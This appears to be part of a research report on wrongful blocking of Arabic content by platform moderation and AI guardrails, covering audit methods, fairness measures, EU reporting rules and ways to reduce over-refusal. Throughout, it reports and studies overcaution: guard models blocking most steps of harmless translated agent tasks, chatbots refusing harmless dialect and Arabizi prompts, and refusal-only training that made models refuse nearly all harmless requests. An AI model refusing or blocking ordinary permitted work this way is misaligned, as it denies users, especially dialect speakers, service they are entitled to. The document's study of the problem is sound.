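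Translating requests changed how often guards blocked an agent's steps only slightly on average, but the change was large for some requests. When Demirkiran and Ernstberger translated "Please show me my unread emails" into Amharic, the share of its 14 steps that the guard Nemotron 3.5 blocked rose from 36% to 93%. Translating a request for a hotel in Paris into Turkish raised the share of its 26 steps that another guard blocked from 12% to 92%. Rewording requests in English had much less effect, so the change in language was the main cause.

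Arabic wasn't among the five languages. Amharic is related to Arabic but has its own script and much less training text, so the Amharic results may exaggerate the problem for Arabic. No one on the team could read Amharic, so they relied on AI models and translation back into English to check the requests.

The guards may also have reacted to a mismatch that the experiment created. The agent's notes often restated the request in English even when the experiment had changed the request to another language. The Amman shop could have the same mismatch if its agent takes notes in English, but perhaps not if the agent works entirely in Arabic.

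*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) reports a test of PolyGuard in Arabic and other languages, though on single sentences instead of agents' actions. PolyGuard flagged 69.0% of harmless Arabic sentences designed as a contrast to hateful ones, the highest rate for any language in the test. The lowest was 56.7%, for Hindi in Latin letters. A gap that size could easily arise by chance, so the test gives little evidence that Arabic fares worse, but it shows that PolyGuard flags far too much in every language tested.

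Arabic does appear in tests of whether agents complete their work. *MAPS* (Hofman, Brokman and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on the same tasks in English and 11 other languages, including Arabic and Hebrew. On GAIA, a set of practical research tasks, accuracy was 47.4% in English and averaged 35.8% in the other languages. Translating the tasks back into English before giving them to the agents raised the average to 42%.

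Those failures aren't necessarily false positives, because an agent can misunderstand an Arabic request and make a bad plan without any guardrail intervening. *Arabic Prompts with English Tools* (2026) found a similar weakness in five open models, which chose and used tools less accurately when both the request and the tool descriptions were in Arabic. If the shop's agent fails to send an invoice, the owner may be unable to tell whether a guardrail blocked it or the agent picked the wrong tool.

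Developers have few resources for distinguishing wrongful refusals from justified ones in Arabic. *From Language to Action in Arabic* (2026) describes Arabic tests of agents as less developed than English ones. Even *Jais 3* (2026), which presents a family of Arabic-centered models for agents, measures over-refusal with English prompts. Its Arabic safety tests cover harmful requests and subjects sensitive in the region.

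### How agents differ from platforms

When Meta mistakenly removes a journalist's post, readers lose information and the journalist loses an audience. A guardrail that mistakenly blocks a shop's invoice interferes with private work rather than public speech. The shop may lose a sale, but the arguments in BSR's review about political participation mostly don't apply. They apply more strongly when a journalist uses an agent to search Arabic news or translate testimony.

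A user can often rephrase a request, which a witness can't do with a video of an airstrike. The shop owner might switch to standard Arabic or English and get the task done. But having to switch puts an extra burden on people who write in dialect, and it doesn't help the customer whose email triggered the detector, who may not know that an agent is handling the shop's messages.

The harms of failing to block something also differ. Leaving up an inciting post can expose thousands of people to it, but the platform can still take it down later. An agent can send money or delete files within seconds, and it may be impossible to undo the action. A cautious check makes sense before such an action, even if it produces some false positives. The case for blocking a draft is weaker if the owner will read it before it is sent.

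Errors are also harder to notice when a detector wrongly blocks content around an AI agent. Meta usually tells users when it removes a post, and they can appeal, though the process often fails them. If a detector drops a customer's email to a shop without telling either of them, the shop never sees the order and the customer gets no reply. Neither knows there is an error to report, so advocacy groups can't collect these cases as Human Rights Watch did with removed posts.

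Some agents give their users more control than a platform does. Claude Code passes on the reason for a block, and Anthropic lets organizations list the code repositories, storage and web domains they trust so that the classifier stops blocking routine work. Someone whose posts Meta keeps removing has no comparable setting. But a list of trusted domains wouldn't stop the classifier from misreading a dialect word.

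## How can an unequal burden of false positives be measured?

EFF wants companies to audit their automated moderation regularly for bias, especially in conflict zones and low-resource languages, but it doesn't set out a method. A sound method needs three things that the existing collections of complaints lack: a random sample of what users wrote, labels from people who understand it, and a count of the harmless posts that the system left alone. Most of this work is the same for a platform's classifier and an AI model's guardrails.

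### Choosing the groups

An overall error rate for Arabic can hide a much higher rate for one dialect, as the tests on Moroccan prompts showed. An auditor should therefore record the language, dialect, script and topic of each post. People who speak the dialects should identify them, because software that handles a dialect badly may also fail to recognize it. If software labeled the hardest Moroccan posts as Algerian, the error rate for Moroccan would look lower than it is.

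Topic matters because some subjects attract far more false positives than others. Suppose a filter removes 2% of harmless posts about armed groups and 0.05% of all other harmless posts, in every dialect. If a tenth of harmless Palestinian posts are about armed groups, but only a hundredth of Moroccan ones, the filter removes about 0.25% of harmless Palestinian posts and 0.07% of harmless Moroccan ones. A harmless Palestinian post is then about 3.5 times as likely to be removed, even though the filter treats both dialects alike within each topic.

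Both comparisons are worth publishing, because the overall gap measures the burden people bear and the gap within a topic helps engineers find the cause. A company shouldn't use the gap within a topic to explain away the overall gap, since people living through a war can hardly avoid writing about it.

Splitting the data by six varieties of Arabic, three ways of writing them and five topics makes 90 groups. If the auditor compared each group with English at the usual 5% significance level, four or five would appear to be treated worse or better by chance, even if the filter treated everyone alike. The auditor should choose a few comparisons in advance and treat any others as leads to follow up.

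### Sampling blocked and allowed content

Appeals are the easiest way to collect examples of mistakes, but they leave out everyone who never appeals. Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body that settles disputes between users and platforms in the EU, received more than 24,000 disputes in the year to March 2026 (Davies, 2026). *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) reports that eight large platforms logged about 630 million moderation actions in an EU database in the second half of 2025 alone. That is fewer than one dispute for every 25,000 actions, and some of the disputes were about posts that a platform had left up.

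The auditor should draw two random samples from each group, one from the posts the system acted on and one from the posts it left alone. The first sample has to cover demotions and account restrictions as well as removals. The company also has to save a copy of each post when it makes its decision, because users delete posts and a sample drawn months later would miss them.

Suppose people write 1,000,000 posts in one dialect in a month, and the system removes 4,000. Speakers of the dialect label 500 of the removed posts and find that 150 (30%) were harmless, which implies 1,200 wrongful removals. They also label 1,000 of the posts that stayed up and find two violations, so about 994,000 of those 996,000 posts were harmless. The false-positive rate is 1,200 out of roughly 995,200 harmless posts, or 0.12%. Allowing for chance in the sample of removed posts, the true rate is probably between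 0.10% and 0.14%.

A single random sample of 1,500 posts would have been far less useful because it would have contained about six removed posts, perhaps two of them removed by mistake.

The sample of allowed posts hardly affects the false-positive rate. If it had contained 20 violations instead of two, the rate would still have been 0.12%. But the auditor needs the sample to estimate the miss rate, because a group may suffer few wrongful removals only because the platform barely moderates its language. This estimate is much rougher, since two violations in 1,000 posts are compatible with about 550 to 7,200 violations among all the posts that stayed up. The system could therefore have missed anywhere from 16% to 72% of violations.

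For a chatbot or an agent, the equivalent samples come from the provider's logs of blocked and unblocked requests. Those logs are the only way to find an email that a detector dropped without notice. Private messages are more sensitive than public posts, so auditors may have to work inside the company or recruit users who agree to share their records.

### Labeling without seeing the decision

Two people who speak the dialect should label each post separately, and a third should settle disagreements. The labelers shouldn't know whether the system removed the post, whether the user appealed or whether the company restored it, because someone who knows a post was removed may start looking for a reason. Mixing the two samples in random order helps to hide this information.

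Each labeler should judge whether the post breaks the company's rule as written and whether leaving it up would risk real harm. A complaint about a road named after a listed *shaheed* broke Meta's old rule but would have hurt no one. The auditor should count the two judgments separately, because a classifier that removes harmless posts under a bad rule can otherwise look accurate.

Native speakers can make mistakes too. Meta's researchers found that annotators were more lenient about hate speech in their own dialect, and two people from the same town may share a political view as well as a dialect. For contested subjects, the auditor should pair labelers from different backgrounds and publish how often they disagreed.

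The raw share of agreement can overstate how reliable the labels are, because two people choosing between "harmless" and "violation" will often agree by chance. A statistic called kappa corrects for this. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. When Zbib and colleagues had two people decide whether chatbots had refused a request, kappa was 0.78 across 300 responses but only 0.49 for those in the Arabizi test. If people agree this poorly on one group, a small difference between that group and another is weak evidence of unequal treatment.

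The auditor can show how much the disagreements matter by calculating the share of mistaken removals twice, first counting every disputed post as a violation and then counting every one as harmless. If both labelers call 130 of the 500 removed posts harmless and disagree about another 40, the share rises from 26% to 34%.

### Counting the burden

No single number captures what a group suffers. The next table compares two invented dialect groups that write the same number of harmless posts.

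| Measure | Dialect A | Dialect B | A compared with B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless posts | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | Equal |
| Active users | 10,000 | 20,000 | Half |
| Wrongful actions | 1,200 | 600 | 2 times |
| False-positive rate | 0.12% | 0.06% | 2 times |
| Wrongful actions per 1,000 users | 120 | 30 | 4 times |
| Weighted days lost per 1,000 users | 2,000 | 146 | 14 times |

The auditor should publish both the ratio between the false-positive rates and the difference between them. The ratio here is two, which would sound just as alarming if the rates were only one and two in a million. The difference is 0.06 percentage points, which sounds trivial but means 600 extra mistakes per million harmless posts.

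Speakers of dialect A post twice as often, so the gap per user is twice as wide as the gap per post. BSR compared Arabic and Hebrew per user. A per-user rate rises when people post more, even if the filter is no less accurate. Because it is an average, 120 wrongful removals per 1,000 users could mean that 120 people each lost one post or that 12 people each lost ten. The auditor should therefore also report the share of users who wrongly lost at least one post.

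The last row accounts for severity and delay. In dialect A, 1,000 of the mistakes were removed posts that came back after ten days on average, and 200 were account suspensions that lasted five days. In dialect B, 580 were posts that came back after four days, and 20 were suspensions of three days. If one day of suspension counts as much as ten days without a post, the total is 20,000 weighted days for dialect A and 2,920 for dialect B.

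The weight of ten is arbitrary. If a day's suspension counted the same as a day without one post, dialect A would still lose about nine times as much per user, so in this case the conclusion doesn't depend on the weight. Where it does, the auditor should say so. For posts that are never restored, the count of lost days needs a cut-off, such as 90 days. A flat daily weight also understates the harm to a journalist, whose report may be worthless after the first day.

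For an AI agent, the auditor should count failed tasks as well as wrongful blocks, because the blocks can cluster in a few tasks.

### Writing the same request in each variety

Sampling real posts shows the burden on each group, but the groups write about different things. To remove that difference, an auditor can run a matched test, giving an AI model the same harmless request in several language varieties and counting how often it refuses each version.

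*SalamahBench* shows how to build such a set on a large scale. It has 8,270 prompts, each in standard Arabic and five dialects, for a total of 49,620. For each model, Abdelnasser and colleagues calculate a "dialect shift", the change in the rate of unsafe answers from standard Arabic to dialect, and check whether it is larger for some kinds of harm than for others. Their prompts are all harmful, but the same calculation on harmless prompts would measure how dialect affects wrongful refusals, and whether the effect is larger for some topics, such as medical questions.

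Translating English prompts is an easy way to fill such a set, but it can make false positives look rarer or more common than they are. A translator may drift toward standard Arabic, so the test misses the problems that real dialect causes. Or the translation may be so unnatural that a model refuses a prompt no one would type. Translation may even change the meaning. For example, Iraqi *hwaya* means "many" but resembles the standard word *hiwaya*, "hobby". Alseelawi and Aljumaily avoided translation because a translated item "measures the translator's output" and keeps the cultural assumptions of its source.

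Writers in each variety can start from a situation instead of a sentence. For example, a woman wants to know whether her mother can take cough syrup with her usual sleeping pills. An Iraqi, a Moroccan, a Palestinian and an English speaker each write the message they would send, and someone else writes it in standard Arabic. Two more speakers of each variety check that the message sounds natural and asks for the same thing. They should throw out doubtful items, as the Mizan reviewers did with rare words and questions that had two defensible answers.

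When native speakers write the prompts, one may mention an overdose and another may not, and the model may react to that detail instead of the dialect. Using several writers for each variety reduces this problem. The auditor can also add a second set of prompts in which only one word changes, for example from *khosh* to its standard equivalent. These prompts may sound less natural, but they are better evidence of whether a particular word triggers a refusal.

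Suppose a model receives 500 requests, each in both standard Arabic and a dialect. It answers both versions of 472 requests and refuses both versions of four. The remaining 24 are the informative ones, because the model treats their two versions differently. It refuses 18 of them only in dialect and six only in standard Arabic. If the variety of Arabic made no difference, a split at least this uneven, in either direction, would occur by chance about 2% of the time.

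### How many items does a test need?

Small tests can miss large differences. For two independent groups of equal size, the number of harmless items needed in each is approximately

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two false-positive rates. The constant 7.85 reflects two conventional standards. If the difference is real, the test should detect it 80% of the time (its power), and if there is no difference, the test should report one only 5% of the time (its significance level).

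To distinguish a false positive rate of 2% from one of 4%, the auditor needs 7.85 × (0.0196 + 0.0384) / 0.0004, or about 1,140 harmless items in each group. With only 50 items in each, as in Mizan's test of Iraqi dialect, the second rate would have to be roughly 18% for the test to be equally likely to detect the difference. A small test that finds no difference is therefore weak evidence that the rates are similar.

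Rarer errors take far larger samples to measure. Telling a false positive rate of 0.1% from one of 0.2% takes about 23,500 harmless items per group. For a platform with rates that low, sampling the removed posts separately and combining the results with the total number of posts takes much less work.

The formula also assumes that the items are independent. If writers turn each situation into five similar messages, a model that refuses one will probably refuse the others. With a correlation of 0.5 between messages about the same situation, the auditor would need three times as many messages, or about 3,420 per group. Writing more situations is usually better than writing more versions of each.

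### Correcting for an imperfect judge

Researchers often use another AI model to decide whether a chatbot refused, because reading thousands of responses takes people too long. The judge makes mistakes, and they can create a gap between groups that doesn't exist. Two properties matter:

- sensitivity, the share of real refusals that the judge recognizes
- specificity, the share of real answers that it correctly recognizes as answers

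If the auditor knows both, the true refusal rate is approximately

(observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

Suppose the judge labels 6% of a chatbot's answers to harmless requests in standard Arabic as refusals, and 13% in Arabizi. The judge's sensitivity is 90% in both, but its specificity is 97% in standard Arabic and 90% in Arabizi. Corrected for the judge's errors, the refusal rates are 0.03/0.87, or 3.4%, in standard Arabic and 0.03/0.80, or 3.8%, in Arabizi. Nearly all of the apparent gap arose because the judge wrongly labeled more of the Arabizi answers as refusals.

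The correction is only as good as the estimate of the judge's accuracy. With a specificity of 92% in Arabizi, the corrected rate would be 6.1%, but with 88% it would be 1.3%. To estimate a specificity of around 95% to within two percentage points, an auditor needs people to check about 460 real answers in that group.

Existing tests fall well short of this. Qwen3Guard, the judge that Zbib and colleagues used, was only 77.5% accurate in Arabizi, compared with at least 87.5% in the other forms of Arabic. The published percentages are consistent with 31 correct judgments out of 40 Arabizi responses. With so few responses, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 62% to 88%. A second judge, Aya Expanse, was 87.5% accurate in Arabizi, so the choice of judge may matter too.

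No one can apply the correction exactly to their Arabizi results either, because they give the judge's accuracy in each form without separating sensitivity from specificity. If both were 77.5%, the corrected rate for ALLaM would be about 41%, close to the judge's uncorrected 45%. For Fanar, the same assumption would change the judge's rate from 3.3% to minus 35%, which is impossible.

The impossible result implies that the judge probably erred mostly by overlooking refusals, at least for Fanar. If it had mistaken 22.5% of Fanar's real answers for refusals, it would have reported at least that many refusals, so its specificity on Fanar's answers must have been about 97% or more. An auditor should therefore measure sensitivity and specificity separately for each variety of Arabic, and for each chatbot if possible.

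### When equal treatment by one measure is unequal by another

Two reasonable standards of fairness can conflict, so even perfect measurements won't settle whether a system is fair. One requires equal false-positive rates, meaning that harmless posts face the same risk of removal in every group. The other requires equal false discovery rates, meaning that the same share of removals is mistaken in every group.

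Suppose two groups write 1,000 posts each. In group A, 200 posts break the rules, and in group B, 20 do. The system catches 80% of the violations in both.

| | Rightly removed | Wrongly removed | False-positive rate | False discovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 160 of 200 | 40 of 800 | 5% | 20% |
| Group B, with A's false-positive rate | 16 of 20 | 49 of 980 | 5% | 75% |
| Group B, with A's false discovery rate | 16 of 20 | 4 of 980 | 0.4% | 20% |

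If harmless posts are equally likely to be removed in both groups, three-quarters of the removals in group B are mistakes. If instead the same share of removals are mistakes in both groups, a harmless post in group A is 12 times as likely to be removed as one in group B.

The reason is an identity that follows from the definitions. If *v* is the share of posts that break the rules and FDR is the false discovery rate, then

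false-positive rate = *v*/(1 − *v*) × FDR/(1 − FDR) × (1 − miss rate)

When *v* differs between groups, at least one of the other three terms must differ too. The system could give both groups the same false-positive rate and the same false discovery rate only by catching a very different share of the violations in each. To match group B's rates of 5% and 75%, for example, it would have to leave up about 93% of the violations in group A.

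*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) covers tools that predict whether defendants will reoffend. It proves that if such a tool's predictions are equally trustworthy for two groups that reoffend at different rates, its false-positive and miss rates can't both be the same across the groups. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a related result for scores. A score can't mean the same probability in both groups if harmless cases get the same average score in both groups and violating cases do too, unless prediction is perfect or the groups' underlying rates are equal.

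The false-positive rate is the better standard for judging the burden on people who follow the rules. In the example, equalizing the false discovery rate would expose harmless speakers in group A to 12 times the risk because other people in their group break the rules more often. The false discovery rate is still worth reporting because a removal with a 75% chance of being wrong deserves much less trust than one with a 20% chance.

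A company can't use the theorems to justify every gap. If it attributes a gap to differing violation rates, it should publish those rates so that others can calculate how much of the gap they explain. Better classifiers also reduce the conflict. If the system caught 98% of violations and wrongly removed 0.1% of harmless posts in both groups, the false discovery rates would be about 0.4% and 5%, instead of 20% and 75%.

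### What EU law requires

The EU's Digital Services Act requires companies to publish some error figures. Under Article 15, in the text from the Council of the European Union, reports on automated moderation must include "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error". Article 42 requires platforms with at least 45 million users in the EU to give these figures "broken down by each official language of the Member States", in the final wording reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*.

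Arabic isn't one of them, so a platform can comply fully without publishing an error rate for it, although many people in the EU speak Arabic. Maltese is on the list and descends from a form of Arabic, but it has its own standard form, written in Latin letters, so its figures can't substitute for Arabic ones.

The law doesn't require platforms to report a false-positive rate, even for the languages it covers. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) sets the format of the reports. Large platforms must give accuracy, precision and recall (one minus the miss rate) for each of the EU's 24 official languages. The false-positive rate appears only among the examples of what companies may discuss in a free-text field.

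Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is a poor measure of this burden. In the first reports under these rules, for the second half of 2025, YouTube reported an accuracy of 98.9% for its moderation of users' content and a recall of 0.15%, according to Trujillo and colleagues. Taken at face value, that recall means its automated systems missed nearly every violation. They could still be accurate because violations are rare, so leaving a post alone is usually correct. Facebook reported an accuracy that rounds to 100% and a recall of 52%.

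Accuracy, precision and recall together give the false-positive rate if all three describe the same set of posts. Snapchat's figures can't all describe the same set, because a system with its reported 94% precision and 95% recall would be at least 89% accurate on any set of posts, and Snapchat reported 84%. TikTok's figures would imply that about 96% of the posts broke the rules, so they probably describe posts that its systems had already singled out.

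Facebook's reported precision in the EU was 96%, which means that 4% of removals were wrong. Meta put the share of wrong removals worldwide at about one in ten in the third quarter of 2025. The EU figure covers automated systems and the worldwide figure covers enforcement more broadly, so the gap doesn't establish that Europeans get better moderation. A figure for Arabic would therefore need a clear statement of what it covered.

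Only Facebook and Instagram gave figures for all 24 languages, while X covered seven. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube reported by country, which would mix Arabic posts written in France with French ones. Snapchat explained that it doesn't generally track the language of its content. A company that doesn't would have to begin doing so before it could report on Arabic.

The reporting rules for mixed content leave another gap. A post counts toward the language of the part that broke the platform's content rules, so a German video with offending English subtitles counts as English. If only the images broke the rules, the post counts toward no language. A removal over visible organs, like that of the Al-Shifa video, would therefore be missing from every language's figures, even if the company had to report on Arabic.

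Companies could still volunteer error rates for Arabic and its dialects in the Commission's template, which asks them to describe, where possible, how error rates vary between groups. Researchers can't calculate these rates from the EU's public database of moderation actions, because it describes the decisions but doesn't include the posts, which they would need to label again.

Under Article 40, researchers at independent institutions can ask a national regulator to order a very large platform to give them data for studying serious risks in the EU. They have to disclose their funding, protect personal data and publish their results free of charge. The platform can ask the regulator to change the request if it doesn't have the data, or if sharing it would endanger security or trade secrets. Trujillo and colleagues note that researchers have met substantial obstacles in using these rules.

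An audit of Arabic posts written by people in Marseille or Berlin would seem to qualify, since the risks the act covers include harm to free expression. Posts written by people in Gaza are a harder case, because the research has to concern risks within the EU.

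## What reduces wrongful blocking, and at what cost?

A company that raises a classifier's threshold makes fewer wrongful removals but leaves up more violations, so its choice of threshold implies a judgment about how bad each kind of mistake is.

### What a threshold implies

Suppose a comment has probability *p* of breaking the rules, and missing a violation does *c* times as much harm as hiding a harmless comment. Leaving the comment up has an expected cost of *c* × *p*, and hiding it has an expected cost of 1 − *p*. Hiding it is the better choice when *p* is above 1/(1 + *c*). Bakalar, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness On The Ground*, ran this calculation backwards for Facebook, where they worked. A company that acts above a threshold *t* behaves as if

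*c* = (1 − *t*)/*t*

The table applies the formula to the thresholds Instagram used for hiding hateful comments in October 2023.

| Threshold | Where Meta used it | Implied cost of a miss, relative to wrongly hiding a comment |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | Normally | 0.25 |
| 40% | Much of the Middle East | 1.5 |
| 25% | The Palestinian territories | 3 |

If the scores were accurate, lowering the threshold from 80% to 25% meant that Meta went from giving a missed violation a quarter of the weight of a wrongly blocked comment to giving it three times the weight, a 12-fold increase. The higher weight may be defensible in a war, when a hateful comment can incite violence. But Meta justified the lowest threshold by saying that more comments in the Palestinian territories broke the rules, and the formula doesn't depend on how common violations are. A comment with a 30% chance of being hateful has a 70%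 chance of being harmless wherever its author lives. By the reasoning of Facebook's own researchers, Meta needed to argue that each missed violation did more harm there.

Meta would have a better defense if the scores were out of date. *Classifier Calibration* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) explains that when violations become more common than they were in a classifier's training data, the same score corresponds to a higher probability of a violation, so the threshold should fall. If hateful comments became six times as common relative to harmless ones, a comment with an old score of 40% would have an 80% chance of being hateful. A comment with an old score of 25% would have that chance only if they became 12 times as common. Hateful comments reportedly rose five- to tenfold across Israel, Lebanon and the Palestinian territories, so outdated scores could explain most or all of the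 first cut, to 40%, but probably not all of the second, to 25%. Meta could check by having people label a sample of comments that scored near each threshold.

### Correcting the scores

A classifier is calibrated if, for example, 80% of the posts it scores at 80% break the rules. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested nine guard models and found that they tended to be overconfident. WildGuard, the best calibrated at judging prompts, had an average gap of 14.4 percentage points between its confidence and its accuracy. Several guards were more than 90% confident in most of their verdicts, so moving the threshold from 50% to 80% would change few decisions. Those models are now old, but an operator should check a new model's calibration before treating its scores as probabilities.

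Engineers can correct a classifier's scores without retraining it. They label a fresh sample of posts and measure what share of the posts at each score break the rules. If 40% of the posts scored at 80% break the rules, the corrected score is 40%.

A correction that makes a classifier's scores accurate on average can still leave them wrong for one dialect. Suppose the corrected classifier gives each of 1,000 posts an 80% chance of breaking the rules, and 900 of the posts are in Egyptian Arabic and 100 in Palestinian Arabic. If 765 of the Egyptian posts and 35 of the Palestinian ones break the rules, the score is exactly right overall, but a Palestinian post with that score has only a 35% chance of being a violation.

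Meta already has a tool for this problem. *MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that searches for groups in which a model's scores are wrong and adjusts those scores. Engineers choose which features it considers, such as a user's country, but don't have to define the groups. Meta uses it on hundreds of models, and it beat a standard correction in 24 of 27 live comparisons. Those results cover many kinds of prediction, so they don't establish how well it would work for Arabic moderation. The program also relies on correct labels, so it would reproduce any mistakes reviewers make when labeling Palestinian Arabic.

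### A separate threshold for each dialect

Setting a different threshold for each dialect is a simpler way to equalize false-positive rates. In the earlier example of two dialects, a threshold of 0.80 removed 0.04% of harmless posts in the familiar dialect and 1% in the unfamiliar one. Raising the threshold to 0.95 for the unfamiliar dialect would lower its rate to 0.04% too.

How many more violations the higher threshold lets through depends on how the classifier scores them. If it scores every post in the unfamiliar dialect 0.15 too high, including violations, the higher threshold just cancels the error. But if it scores only the harmless posts too high, the higher threshold lets many more violations through. For example, if violations' scores average 0.85 with a standard deviation of 0.15, the share the classifier catches falls from 63% to 25%.

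*Insufficiently Justified Disparate Impact* (2023) tests separate thresholds on COMPAS, a much-studied dataset about criminal defendants and whether they reoffended. With a single threshold of 0.45, the false-positive rate was 44.8% for Black defendants and 22.0% for everyone else. With thresholds of 0.5 for Black defendants and 0.4 for everyone else, the rates were 34.3% and 32.5%. The gap almost disappeared, but partly because the number of other defendants wrongly flagged rose by about half. The share of reoffending Black defendants who were correctly flagged also fell, from 72.0% to 62.8%. Raising only the threshold for Black defendants would have cut the gap from 23 points to 12 without flagging anyone new.

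Bakalar and colleagues oppose using separate thresholds simply to equalize error rates. The group that breaks the rules more often usually gets the more lenient threshold, which implies that bullying by its members matters less. They also point out that a group can lower its false-positive rate by posting more messages like "Happy birthday!", which no filter would remove. Comparing posts on the same topic reduces this problem.

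The objection to separate thresholds is strongest when the scores are accurate. Two posts with the same score would then be equally likely to break the rules, yet the company would remove one and keep the other because of its dialect. But if the classifier scores a dialect too high or too low, a single threshold treats people unequally. A score of 0.95 in one dialect may indicate the same probability of a violation as 0.80 in another, so using those scores as the two thresholds would apply the same standard of proof. Bakalar and colleagues accept separate thresholds in this case because their principle concerns the real probability of a violation at the threshold rather than the raw score.

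Even then, the company has to know which dialect a post is in, and a post often fits more than one. In *Revisiting Common Assumptions about Arabic Dialects in NLP*, Keleg, Goldwater and Magdy (2025) had speakers from 11 countries judge 978 tweets in dialect. Of these tweets, 56% were valid in more than one of five regional dialects, and 12% were valid in all five. The overlap wasn't limited to very short tweets. Levantine Arabic shared more sentences with other regions than Gulf or Yemeni Arabic did.

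If a tweet scoring 0.85 is equally valid in Levantine and Gulf Arabic, software might remove or keep it depending on which dialect the software assigns. Users could also learn to add a few words from the dialect with the more lenient threshold. If the company used the author's location instead, Palestinians would face a different rule from Jordanians who write exactly the same thing.

Correcting the scores is therefore usually better than setting a threshold for each dialect. Tax and colleagues allow groups to overlap, so a post could count as partly Levantine and partly Gulf. A separate threshold makes more sense as a temporary fix for an easily recognized variety, such as Arabizi, once people have confirmed that the classifier misreads it. Either way, the company needs labeled examples of each variety. Abdelnasser and colleagues found that a model's safety in standard Arabic didn't predict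 whether dialect would make it more or less safe, or by how much.

### Retraining a model

Developers can also retrain a model to change what it refuses, but this safety training can easily go wrong. Zbib and colleagues retrained the five small models whose wrongful refusals they had measured. When they trained the models only on examples of refusals, three of them (ALLaM, Fanar and Llama 3) refused at least 96% of harmless prompts within ten training steps, or about 320 examples. The two Qwen models refused more than 80% within 30 steps. All five also refused nearly every harmful prompt, so the training would have looked successful in a test that used only harmful prompts.

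Mixing in helpful answers prevented this collapse. The selected mixture was 95% helpful answers and 5% refusals for four of the models, and 80% helpful answers and 20% refusals for Fanar. Each cell in the table gives the share of harmless prompts refused, then the share of harmful prompts refused.

| Model | Before | Mixed training | Mixed, then preference training | Mixed, with a guard model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
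| ALLaM | 19.4% / 86.2% | 16.5% / 92.3% | 16.3% / 88.1% | 16.9% / 89.2% |
| Fanar | 28.8% / 74.7% | 14.0% / 90.0% | 30.1% / 97.2% | 22.0% / 93.7% |
| Llama 3 | 10.6% / 79.6% | 22.0% / 92.8% | 31.3% / 96.2% | 18.5% / 89.9% |
| Qwen2.5 (3B) | 9.5% / 71.1% | 22.6% / 92.8% | 17.9% / 86.1% | 14.8% / 82.4% |
| Qwen2.5 (7B) | 8.3% / 69.9% | 18.6% / 92.4% | 13.7% / 89.5% | 11.6% / 86.9% |

After mixed training, ALLaM and Fanar, the two models built for Arabic, refused more harmful prompts and fewer harmless ones. The other three models refused many more harmful prompts, but also more than twice as many harmless ones as before.

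The researchers had chosen settings that would refuse at least 90% of harmful prompts. Raising that target to 95% increased the refusal of harmless prompts by 7.8 to 9.2 percentage points for three models and by 23.4 points for ALLaM. No setting they tried got Fanar to 95%. The ALLaM figure may overstate the increase, because another setting refused 94.8% of harmful prompts, three short of the target out of 1,254, and only 24.3% of harmless ones.

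Mixed training made the larger Qwen model refuse about 280 more harmful prompts and 1,100 more harmless ones, or four harmless prompts for each harmful one. Moving to the 95% target made it refuse about 34 more harmful prompts and 940 more harmless ones, or roughly 28 to one. About a tenth of the test prompts were harmful. If only one in 100 were, which might be closer to ordinary use, moving to the 95% target would add over 300 wrongful refusals for each extra harmful prompt refused.

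When a model doesn't effectively refuse a harmful prompt, its response isn't always harmful. Human reviewers judged 25 of 44 such responses harmful. The others were partial refusals, confused replies or safe redirections.

Preference training, or DPO, shows a model pairs of answers and teaches it to favor the better one. Here, it favored refusing harmful prompts and favored helpful answers over refusals for harmless ones. This reduced wrongful refusals in both Qwen models but raised them in Llama from 22.0% to 31.3%. ALLaM's rate of wrongful refusals hardly changed, but it refused fewer harmful prompts. Fanar's figures come from an earlier version of the training, in which both answers to each harmless prompt were helpful.

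None of this did much to reduce wrongful refusals of Arabizi. The researchers had translated the harmful training prompts into standard Arabic. After mixed training, ALLaM refused 43.3% of harmless Arabizi prompts, down from 45.0%, while Llama's rate rose from 49.6% to 57.1%. Adding harmless Arabizi examples is an obvious next step. A similar fix worked for an English classifier that rated innocuous comments as toxic if they contained words such as "gay" or "muslim". According to Bakalar and colleagues, researchers at Jigsaw, a Google unit, added neutral sentences containing those words to the training data, which improved the system overall.

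The wording of the refusals in the training data may matter too. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) divides each refusal into a stock phrase that declines the request and an explanation of what is wrong with the request. Training on the explanations alone reduced wrongful refusals and rarely made models less safe. The stock phrases had encouraged models to react to superficial cues. If an unfamiliar dialect is one of those cues, the same change might help Arabic speakers.

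### How can adding a guard reduce refusals?

When Zbib and colleagues added Llama Guard 3 to the original Fanar, its wrongful refusals fell from 28.8% to 5.4%, and it refused more harmful prompts. A guard that only blocks can't reduce refusals, because the model's own refusals still stand, so this guard must sometimes have overridden the model or caused it to answer differently. For example, the system might run the model again when the guard classifies a prompt as safe. This is an inference, because the paper doesn't describe how the guard and the models were connected.

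A guard that can overrule a refusal can also let harmful requests through. After mixed training, adding the guard reduced the smaller Qwen model's refusals of harmless prompts from 22.6% to 14.8%, but it also reduced refusals of harmful ones from 92.8% to 82.4%. With the guard, the retrained Fanar refused more of both. Llama Guard 3 doesn't officially support Arabic, and a guard built for the language might do better. For now, a developer has to test each combination of model and guard.

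Reading a model's internal activity may offer finer control over what it refuses. Zbib and colleagues found a signal inside each model that distinguished harmful prompts from harmless ones fairly well, and set a threshold on it for refusals. With this method, Llama refused 19.5% of harmless prompts and 93.5% of harmful ones, slightly better than mixed training on both counts. The harmful prompts used to set the threshold and those used in the test came from different parts of the same collection, so the method may do less well on unfamiliar prompts.

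### Reviewers, reasons and appeals

Better models won't remove every error, so users also need ways to get mistakes corrected. EFF made eight recommendations in July 2026, based partly on the Santa Clara Principles:

- Automation should help human moderators, not replace them.
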